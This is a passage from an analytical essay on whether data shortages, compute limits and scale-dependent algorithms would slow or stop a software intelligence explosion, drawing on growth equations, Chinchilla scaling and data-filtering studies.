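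Company budgets might also grow faster as AI gets better. Data spend would then be part of a feedback loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more data, which makes the models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their equations, along with similar ones for compute, but expect loops that run through the economy to be slower than those inside a company's research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), such loops help research overcome diminishing returns. The paper's simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors.

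The last possibility is that *AI systems make the data*. Suppose the amount of useful data they produce is proportional to the number of AI workers that the chips can run, and so to software efficiency. Replacing D with S in the multiplier equation gives:

S = A × S^θ, so S = A^(1/(1−θ))

Better algorithms now help twice, directly and by producing more data, so the threshold of 1 applies to r / (1 − θ) instead of r. In the fast case, θ is 0.59, which raises the value from 0.67 to about 1.6 and makes possible an explosion that frozen data would have prevented. In the slow case, the value rises only from 0.32 to 0.44.

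| What happens to data | Software at 3x a year before automation | Software at 10x a year before automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | r = 0.32, progress slows | r = 0.67, progress slows |
| Grows exponentially at its past rate | Settles at 2.9x a year | Settles at about 100x a year |
| Made by AI systems | r = 0.44, progress slows | r = 1.6, progress accelerates |

In the fast case, if the first doubling of software efficiency after automation takes a month (with λ set to 1), the first five doublings take 2.8 months with no data term, 3.1 months if AI systems make the data, and 11 months if data is frozen. Software still improves 32-fold with frozen data, but the sixth doubling takes almost another six months.

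Whether AI-made data brings r back to its original value depends on how fast data spend grew in the past. If software efficiency grew faster than data spend, tying data to software makes data grow faster relative to software than it did before, and r ends up higher than in the model without data. If data spend grew faster than software, as it did under Bradley's assumption, r ends up lower. Suppliers' revenue suggests slower growth in data spend, in which case AI-made data would do more to speed up an explosion.

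If data spend grew only as fast as compute in the fast case, θ would be 1.18. More data would then improve software enough to produce even more data, and progress would explode without any new algorithms. That seems very unlikely, so either bought data accounted for less than two thirds of developers' progress, or AI-made data doesn't grow in proportion to the number of AI workers. AI-made data could easily grow more slowly, since a million copies of a model may produce a lot of similar data, and companies can't be sure it is as useful as the data experts sell.

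Holding experiment compute fixed cuts all of these values of r to a third. The 1.6 in the table becomes 0.54, so the explosion disappears again. The original r of 2.0 also becomes too low for an explosion. For most of the figures here, fixed experiment compute rules out an explosion even before data spending is taken into account.

### How easily one input can replace another

Cutting r to a third relies on labour and compute combining through a Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results, as the research-input equation does. Under this function, more labour always raises output, even when compute is fixed, but each doubling of labour less than doubles output.

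Other production functions make it easier or harder to replace one input with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cobb-Douglas has a σ of 1. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows any fixed value:

F = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here w is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits output. In the extreme case, the Leontief function, σ is 0 and the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, where adding drivers does nothing once every taxi has one.

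When labour and compute are complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without end. If both inputs start at 1 and compute stays there, F rises towards a limit of w^(1/ρ).

| Function | σ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research input, with fixed compute and equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CES, substitutes | above 1 | No limit |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | No limit, but with a penalty |
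| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 2x |
| Leontief | 0 | 1x, so no gain |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the economists' objection to an explosion with ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. That is still very fast, but it is a fixed ceiling, whereas acceleration would be unlimited if σ were only slightly higher, at 1.

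Bradley and the AI researcher David Rein disagree about which production function fits AI research, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. More researchers could save compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones, or learning more from small ones. But at some point they have to test whether an idea works in a large model, because they can't find that out by thinking alone.

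In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question with data. They first worked out what an explosion requires. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share must exceed 1, which is the same reduction of r that Ho and Whitfill make. If σ is below 1, new ideas must get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

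They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies respond by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and labor are good substitutes. Research compute per employee rose enough to give an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

But researchers might need experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than compute in general. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than salaries because the largest models have grown quickly. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10 when they allowed for this. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case. Better software doesn't relax this constraint. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also lets companies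 train better frontier models with the same compute, so the number of frontier-scale experiments they can run stays the same.

Data from the same companies and years therefore support almost opposite conclusions. The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was always one third of training compute. This in effect assumes that the number of possible frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The result near zero is a good reason to take the compute limit seriously, but it depends much too heavily on this assumption to rule out an explosion.

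Nobody seems to have estimated σ between data and the other inputs. In the research-input model, even strong complementarity would leave a lot of room for growth because data's share is small. If data were fixed and had a weight of 10%, unlimited growth in labour and compute could multiply research input by up to 10 at ρ = −1, and by up to 100,000 at ρ = −0.2. Fixed compute with a weight of 60% would be a much tighter limit, capping the increase at 1.7x and 13x respectively.

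Complementarity would matter more in the multiplier model. That model treats software efficiency as A × D^θ, which assumes that a better algorithm gives the same percentage gain however little data there is. This seems roughly right for text filtering and model architecture, but wrong for reinforcement learning, which needs suitable tasks. If most future progress depends on data in the way reinforcement learning does, freezing data would cap software efficiency instead of only slowing its growth.

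However, a scarce input doesn't have to stay scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In this model, better AI gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. For data, that would mean AI systems learning to write tasks, demonstrate skills and grade answers quickly enough that the work left for human experts never holds up the rest.

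## When data needs and efficiency gains depend on scale

Bradley also wanted growth models to allow for "scale-dependent data", but didn't define the term. It could mean that larger training runs need more data, that the same dataset helps a small model more than a large one (or the reverse), or that more capable models need data that is harder to make and find. The distinction matters in a software intelligence explosion because models become more capable while the stock of chips, and so the size of the largest training run, hardly changes.

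### Why larger training runs need more text

The best-known evidence comes from the research that produced Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text:

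loss = floor + P ÷ N^p + Q ÷ D^q

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The floor is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can shrink one penalty only by enlarging the other.

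To get the lowest loss at each compute budget, D should grow as compute to the power p ÷ (p + q). If p and q are equal, that power is 0.5, so text and parameters both grow with the square root of compute, and a developer with four times the compute should double both. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power for text in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that text and parameters should grow at the same rate only if p equals q. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that p and q are nearly equal in practice.

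Developers had previously followed a rule from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), under which each tenfold increase in compute required only 1.8 times as much text, compared with about 3.2 times under the Chinchilla rule. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the text needed grows about 10-fold under the old rule and 100-fold under the new one. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models trained with the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

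Other groups have since found much the same rate of growth. One of the replications that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reviews found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is better. Many developers go far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute uses about 5.5 times as much text. But as long as the ratio stays constant, text still grows with the square root of compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, text has to grow about 2.2x a year.

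The formula counts all tokens processed, including repeats. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that repeating text helps, though less with each pass, and that adding computer code can stretch a limited supply of text by a further factor of two. Later work treats about four passes as the point where repetition starts to lose its value.

Better training methods can stretch a dataset much further. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several models separately on the same text, with stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined their predictions. They estimated that with unlimited compute, this would match an ordinary approach with 5.17 times as much data. *q0* (2026) reports a gain of 12.9x from a similar approach. Even the baseline in that paper trained eight models for 32 passes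 each, so saving data this way takes a great deal of compute. That makes sense when compute is growing faster than the supply of text, but not when chips are the scarce input.

### Why a filter that helps small models can hurt large ones

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) tested when repetition cancels out the benefit of filtering, using models that match images to captions. The researchers started with 128 million image–caption pairs and applied a popular filter that kept about a tenth of them. When the models saw 128 million examples in training, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5%. When they saw more than 450 million, the unfiltered pairs gave better results, because models trained on the filtered set had by then seen each pair more than 30 times.

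They also varied the strictness of another filter. In the shortest runs, keeping only the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best, and keeping 40% worked worst. In runs 20 times longer, the order reversed.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that whether filtering helps a language model depends on the model's size as well as on repetition. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2%. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

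Large models benefited even from text that looks useless. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with each page's words shuffled, models with 330 million parameters performed slightly better. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" are related. False statements would presumably do more harm than scrambled ones, but in a small check of exam topics, pages that supported the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

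These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens in a large Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They also extrapolate far beyond their experiments, which used samples of at most 10 billion tokens and models of at most 7 billion parameters. But strict filters already leave too little text for some purposes. One widely used filtered collection has 3.8 trillion tokens, so four passes over it would supply about 15 trillion, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion at the Chinchilla ratio.

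These results support the suspicion that strict filtering did more for Patel's very small models than it would for large ones.

### Why more capable models need harder data

The evidence for this kind of scale dependence is weaker, because it comes from interviews and purchases rather than controlled experiments. Developers drop training tasks that a model almost always solves, so a better model uses up a given set of tasks sooner.

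Harder tasks tend to take experts longer, so they cost more even if hourly rates stay the same. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a thousand tasks that each take an expert four hours cost $400,000. A thousand tasks that each take two working weeks cost $8 million, or 20 times as much. A developer may need fewer long tasks, since each covers more skills, but nobody seems to have measured how the number needed changes with task length.

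Some of the data that more capable models need hardly exists. Davidson gives the example of data on research taste, meaning good judgement about which ideas to pursue. Developers have plenty of code to train on but far fewer records of how good researchers choose their experiments. If skills learned from one kind of task don't transfer well to others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of AI research.

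A model needs this kind of data because of what it can already do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. If a new method let a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, that model would still learn very little from easy tasks.

### A speed limit from data

Suppose that the data a model needs rises with its effective compute:

data needed = k × E^η

E is effective compute, k is a constant, and η is the elasticity of the need for data with respect to effective compute. If developers can't make progress without the data, its supply has to grow at least as fast as the need. In natural-log growth rates,

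η × growth of E ≤ growth of data

so

growth of E ≤ growth of data ÷ η

If η is 0.5 and usable data triples every year, data grows at a rate of 1.1. Effective compute can then grow at a rate of at most 2.2, or 9x a year. Raising data's yearly growth factor to the power 1 ÷ η gives the same limit, here 3² = 9.

| Growth of usable data per year | Limit on effective compute, η = 0.25 | Limit, η = 0.5 | Limit, η = 1 |
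| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 16x | 4x | 2x |
| 3x | 81x | 9x | 3x |
| 5x | 625x | 25x | 5x |

Growth of 9x a year is fast, with a doubling every 3.8 months. But each doubling takes as long as the last, so progress is exponential and the growth rate doesn't rise. Even a very high r wouldn't raise it, because research can't push effective compute past the limit set by data.

The limit may not bind for a while. If a developer starts with ten times the data it needs and η is 0.5, effective compute can grow 100-fold before the surplus runs out, even with no new data. Better sample efficiency also raises the limit, because it lowers k. If data triples each year and the amount needed for a given level of effective compute halves each year, the effect is the same as a sixfold annual increase in data, and the limit rises 36x a year. If AI researchers improved sample efficiency faster and faster,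 the limit would rise faster and faster too.

The current pace of progress gives a reason to doubt the 9x limit. With training compute growing 5x a year and software improving 3x to 10x a year, effective compute is growing 15x to 50x a year. For η to be 0.5, usable data and sample efficiency together would have to be growing about 4x to 7x a year, unless developers are using up an old surplus. That is possible, but η could also be lower, or the need for data might not depend on effective compute. The value of 0.5 comes from the Chinchilla rule, which is about physical compute.

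### Physical compute or capability

Because of this difference, the amount of text needed for a training run does not limit how fast software can improve. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 operations trains a model with about 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens. If AI researchers then make the software 100 times more efficient without adding any chips, the next run has the effective compute of a 10^29 run with the old software. A 10^29 run with the old software would have needed 580 trillion tokens, more than the 200 to 500 trillion that Mohri and colleagues cite for the whole internet. But the new run still uses 10^27 operations, so it still needs only about 58 trillion tokens.

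Software progress could change the best ratio of text to parameters, as the Chinchilla result did. A correction like that would raise the need for text once, but the speed limit applies only if the need keeps growing. The Chinchilla formula does not imply that it will when chips are fixed.

The same goes for filtering. The best filter depends on how large the model is and how many times it trains on the same text, and both depend mainly on physical compute. If the number of chips stays fixed, a filter that works well at the start of an intelligence explosion should keep working.

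Harder data is different because models need more of it as they become more capable. A model whose effective compute grows 100-fold on the same chips will have mastered many of its old training tasks. If it can learn only from harder ones, and only human experts can supply them, the limit applies, and it would take effect sooner if software improved faster.

| What changes with scale | What it follows | What happens in a software intelligence explosion |
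| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of text in a training run | Physical compute | Stays about the same, so it sets no speed limit |
| How strictly to filter text | Physical compute and the stock of text | Stays about the same, so it sets no speed limit |
| Difficulty and rarity of tasks and demonstrations | Capability | Keeps rising, so it can set a speed limit |

The amount of text would matter again in a broader intelligence explosion where AI also speeds up chip production. If physical compute grew 100x in a year, a developer would need ten times as much text, or ways to get more out of each token.

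Bradley's expectation that scale-dependent data would slow a software intelligence explosion makes most sense if the need for data grows with capability. Bradley may well have meant this, since dividing data into quantity, quality and coverage distinguishes more text from better data or missing kinds of data. The speed limit is still only as reliable as its η. The Chinchilla value is based on hundreds of training runs, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how the need for expert data grows with capability.

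### Algorithms that gain more from larger runs

Efficiency gains can also depend on scale, even if data is plentiful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the progress from 2012 to 2023 in terms of individual inventions. They started with ablations, in which they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The model was a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters.

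Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function raised efficiency by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a better optimiser by 1.67. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. Because the changes overlapped, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with four components reverted at once. The gains stayed about the same as the models grew.

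The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different because its benefit grew with compute. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The researchers trained both types at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. Loss above the floor of 1.9 scaled with compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute cut this remaining loss by 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

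That small difference compounds. An LSTM needs about 24 times more compute (10^(0.093/0.067)) to match the improvement a Transformer gets from 10 times more, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x as the target loss fell. Extrapolating the curves gives an advantage of about 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels.

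The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. The two rules work about equally well in small runs, but at the scale of 2023 runs the new one was 3.7 times as efficient. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6, including an assumed 2x from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360x, or 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88%.

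The greatest weakness is the small scale of the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it on 40 tokens per parameter takes roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. The 2023 figures are for 1.3 × 10^22 operations, so they depend on the curves holding over nearly five more orders of magnitude. Anson Ho called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic and warned that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

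Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the gap between the two exponents. If the gap is 25% larger or smaller and the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x. A cruder test gives 17x to 2.16 million x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain either way, so their large share is better supported than the total. LSTMs might also scale better than the experiments suggest, because researchers have spent far less effort learning how to scale them.

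The true share could also be higher, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models save a constant 2x in compute. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites one estimate of 7x at 10^22 operations and another of 20x at 10^20. Both studies found that the saving grows with compute.

None of this shows that larger models need more data, because the experiments used the same web text throughout and didn't compare datasets. The Chinchilla rule is the only case where both data needs and efficiency gains depend on scale. For a run at the 2023 compute level, the paper's formulas give 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and 6 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens under Chinchilla's. A developer therefore needed nearly nine times as much text to get the 3.7x saving. A Transformer's advantage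 over an LSTM doesn't require such an increase in text.

### What this does to r

If known algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow, some measured software progress comes from adding chips rather than from research. That part of the progress would stop once compute stopped growing. Davidson accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, for example from 1.4 to 0.7, which is below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

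Tillman calculated a similar figure from the earlier version of the study. With the actual growth in compute, software efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155x, doubling about every 13 months, or roughly half as fast. Tillman describes this halving as very approximate and notes that the result depends on the level at which compute is fixed.

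The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Most of the 155x comes from the invention of the Transformer. By the latest figures, if compute had stopped growing just after that, at its 2017 level, the Transformer's advantage would have stayed near 77x and the Chinchilla rule would have saved almost nothing. The remaining improvements would have given 2.6x by 2023, only about a quarter as many doublings as the rise of roughly 50x with growing compute. So r could fall by half if automated researchers find something as important as the Transformer, and by much more if they find only the usual small improvements. The calculation leaves out gains from better data and post-training, which might have continued without more compute.

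Davidson calls this a compute bottleneck rather than a data bottleneck because it arises from the fixed stock of chips. Even free, unlimited data wouldn't restore the lost gains, because the Transformer's advantage grows with larger training runs. The label also helps forecasters avoid counting the same slowdown twice. If they have already lowered r because training compute is fixed, they shouldn't lower it again for "scale-dependent data" unless they mean the separate need for harder tasks.

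Fixed compute could also make new algorithms harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. An algorithm that looks mediocre in small experiments might be the best one at full scale, but a researcher with limited compute might never test it at that scale.

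Scale dependence could make an explosion more likely in one way. Compute would be fixed, but at a much higher level than in the past. A new scale-dependent algorithm would deliver its full gain at that level as soon as researchers found it, as the Transformer would have if it had been invented in 2023 instead of 2017. Tillman adds that larger runs may let researchers find useful algorithms that nobody could have noticed at smaller scales, so past rates of progress may be a poor guide. This argument is more speculative than the case for a lower r because it relies on algorithms that nobody has found yet.

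Progress that comes from better data may avoid the compute bottleneck. Ho suggests that AI systems might keep improving on fixed chips just by building better reinforcement learning environments. But gains from data can also depend on scale. Tillman expects this of reinforcement learning, because a small model rarely succeeds often enough to learn from its successes, though no one has measured the gain across a range of compute levels. An explosion driven by better environments would also need a steady supply of harder tasks, the one kind of data need that keeps rising when chips are fixed.

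## Would a shortage of new data slow the explosion or stop it?

Even with a fixed stock of chips, a developer would need harder tasks and examples of missing skills as its models improved. The argument that a shortage of such data would hold back a software intelligence explosion has four premises:

1. Further progress needs new data from the real world.
2. AI systems cannot generate that data themselves.
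3. Collecting it takes calendar time, which faster research does little to shorten.
4. The need for it does not shrink as algorithms improve.

Data is a lasting limit only if all four are true. If only the fourth is false, for example, an explosion might begin slowly and then speed up once researchers find algorithms that need less data.

### The need for data from the real world

For most jobs, the internet has plenty of writing about the work but hardly any record of people doing it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Software is an exception because the code people post online is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to code would have taken tens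 of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other jobs still lack an equivalent source of data.

DePue similarly argues that gaps in data coverage would limit even a perfectly efficient learner, because it can't learn from data that doesn't exist. A lot of knowledge is tacit or undocumented, so it exists only inside organisations or in people's heads. DePue believes today's models would be as good at accounting and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally complete data for them.

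David Rein challenged the premise with a thought experiment in which an ideal learning algorithm reaches superintelligence using only existing data. Bradley replied that this assumes a miracle. Rein may be right that such an algorithm is possible in principle, but a forecast also depends on whether researchers would find one early enough to matter, and nobody knows how to build one.

The premise is weaker for AI research than for other work. Most of Reed's examples, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or managing a large company, involve skills that AI systems could learn after a software intelligence explosion. During the explosion they mainly need to be good at AI research, which happens in the data centre. Davidson points out that a developer can watch its AI researchers fail at a task and then build training data to fix the problem. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt described rewarding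 a model for how well it trains much smaller models on just eight chips. Partial progress is visible on such a task, but often not when a model is trying to prove a theorem.

Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research isn't so self-contained, because it also depends on skills people learn from experience, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Greenblatt expects that the hardest skill to train will be making decisions about very large experiments, because a developer gets only a few tries at them. The developer could do more of its research at a smaller scale, where it gets more tries, but its models would perform somewhat worse. So the first premise probably holds for a small but important part of AI research.

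### Data that AI systems could make for themselves

Bradley doubts that language models can simulate the world well enough to replace real-world data. Transformer describes the sceptics' view as a catch-22 in which models can't create realistic data about messy situations until they understand those situations, and can't understand them without the data.

The catch-22 doesn't apply to tasks that are easier to check than to solve. A model can write many maths problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Those solutions are better than its average attempt, so it can learn from them. Greenblatt suggested a similar method for AI research, in which a developer puts a subtle bug into the code for a training run, asks a model to find it, and grades the answer against the known bug. Patel, who is generally sceptical of an explosion, cited AI's rapid progress in mathematics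 as a reason to take this kind of training seriously.

Automatic checks can be wrong, though. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. If AI systems wrote both the tasks and the graders during an explosion, scores could keep rising after real gains had stopped. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

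Reed also thinks some data is impossible to simulate. Whether people will buy a new product depends on preferences they reveal only when they choose, so the data doesn't exist until the product is on sale. The rules of chess, by contrast, are a perfect simulation of the game, and AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, mastered it in four hours. Self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because safety limits how quickly developers can test each version on real roads.

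AI research is closer to chess in this respect, because a training run is a real experiment whose result doesn't depend on how well a language model can simulate the world. The second premise is therefore false for much of AI research, although it may be true of many other jobs. But experiments use chips, so AI systems that made their data this way would partly replace a shortage of data with a shortage of compute.

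### How long it takes to collect data

Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits how fast anyone can build RL environments. His company makes environments that train models to withstand prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. To write the tasks, it needs people who are very good at such attacks, and they are in limited supply. He warns that going too fast will "just produce slop". Higher pay could attract these experts from other employers, but it wouldn't quickly increase the supply.

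Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Reed suspects that even if every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and helped the AI when it got stuck, developers would need months of recordings just to begin. The first attempt would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed thinks delays like these could add several years. DePue also expects data collection to determine how fast AI can automate the economy.

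Davidson is much more optimistic, estimating that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI systems would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people working for four months is 333 years of work. But Davidson is describing the period after an explosion, when AI systems might need no more data than a person does. Today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, according to Forethought, so they would learn much less from 300 years of recordings.

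The recordings would also last no longer than four months, so they could show how an engineer fixes a faulty machine, but not how a decision turned out three years later. Recording ten times as many people wouldn't help with that.

Some companies might refuse to share their data. Davidson imagines three companies in the sandwich industry that each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry's yearly profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company can claim $4 of that because it owns the missing data. An equal share of the $9 is $3, so each company has a reason not to sell. Davidson still expects most companies to sell eventually, perhaps through deals in which the developer trains a model that only the seller can use. Where firms compete with one another, Davidson's guess is that AI could learn to do most of the work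 less than a year after the explosion.

Collecting data on AI research should be faster, because developers already employ the people whose work they need to record, but it still takes some time. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which says an engineer spends a week on each environment to address a single observed weakness in a model. A week hardly matters when a new model takes months to develop, but it would matter a lot if AI systems were making a year's progress every month.

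### Whether better algorithms would need less data

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so it must be possible to learn from far less data than AI models use today. Davidson lists several ways to reduce the data AI needs, including more efficient training algorithms, better synthetic data, entirely new approaches, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from its input without any change to its parameters. Learning algorithms also transfer to new subjects better than trained models do. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

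Bradley's second reply to Rein was that finding the ideal algorithm may itself need data. Researchers need data to compare candidate algorithms. Reed asks how AI systems in a data centre could tell which of two algorithms learns better on the job without a realistic set of problems to test them on.

Davidson answers that researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as maths and coding, and then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government IT systems. An algorithm that worked on all of them would probably work elsewhere too. Evolution shaped human learning only for life on the savanna, yet people now use it for abstract mathematics. This seems a good answer for AI research and office work, where realistic test tasks are easy to find. It is less convincing for factory work or face-to-face negotiation.

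The record on sample efficiency is mixed. Reed sees little sign of large gains, because better data may explain much of past progress, and Davidson agrees that the trend in training is unclear. The techniques that get the most out of a fixed amount of text use a lot of extra compute, which would be scarce during an explosion.

In-context learning seems to have improved. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt estimated that after an hour on a large code base, a current model can understand it about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet might have matched a person with a day's experience. No model yet matches someone who has spent two years on the code. Greenblatt's figures are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the fourth premise is already becoming less true in programming.

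### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Davidson doesn't think a shortage of data would stop an explosion from accelerating, but expects it to slow progress in two ways.

One is the human-quality ceiling, which is roughly the best data developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate is below the ceiling, and one by a superintelligent system would be above it. Until now, developers have mostly improved their data by moving closer to the ceiling. They have removed bad text, hired better experts, and turned existing software into training tasks.

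Those methods become less useful once models are better than the experts. AI systems then have to create better examples than any they have seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for a very long time and training the next model to reach the same answer faster. This also uses scarce compute. The experts' own ability isn't a hard limit, because they can already write tasks that they couldn't solve but whose answers they can check.

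Davidson's other slowdown, the "paradigm tax", happens because new inventions make old training data less relevant. Today's models understand the Transformer well because they have seen millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI systems doing research replaced it with something better, no such material would exist, and they might be worse than people at working with their own invention.

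Adding a few AI-written papers to the training data wouldn't solve this, because current models need to see a concept used in many different ways. AI systems could write many varied examples, but that would take time and compute, and synthetic text is often less useful than human text. They could also avoid the tax by sticking to familiar techniques, but then they would miss some of the best new ideas. Davidson expects the tax to disappear once AI systems learn new concepts as efficiently as people do.

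Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. This limit is a judgement, not the output of a model. In Forethought's illustration, AI without a data bottleneck would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the bottleneck, those stages might take 6 and 1.5 months. If the ceiling and the tax each made every stage take 50% longer, together they would make the explosion 2.25 times as long, so Davidson's limit holds only if at least one of them is smaller than that or goes away.

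### When a handicap leaves acceleration intact

Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate because a data shortage would slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months with plenty of data. If a shortage makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

That conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. Suppose instead that the shortage doesn't affect the first improvement, doubles the time needed for the second, and quadruples it for the third. Each improvement then takes 12 months, so progress continues at a steady pace instead of accelerating.

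Data collection can end the acceleration even if the delay it causes never grows, as long as it adds a fixed amount of time to each improvement rather than a fixed percentage. Suppose the research for the first three improvements takes 12, 6 and 3 months, and each then needs three months of data collection that can begin only once the research is done. The improvements take 15, 9 and 6 months in total. Later ones keep getting shorter, but none can take less than three months.

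| Improvement | Plenty of data | Always 50% longer | Always three months longer | Handicap doubles each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12 |

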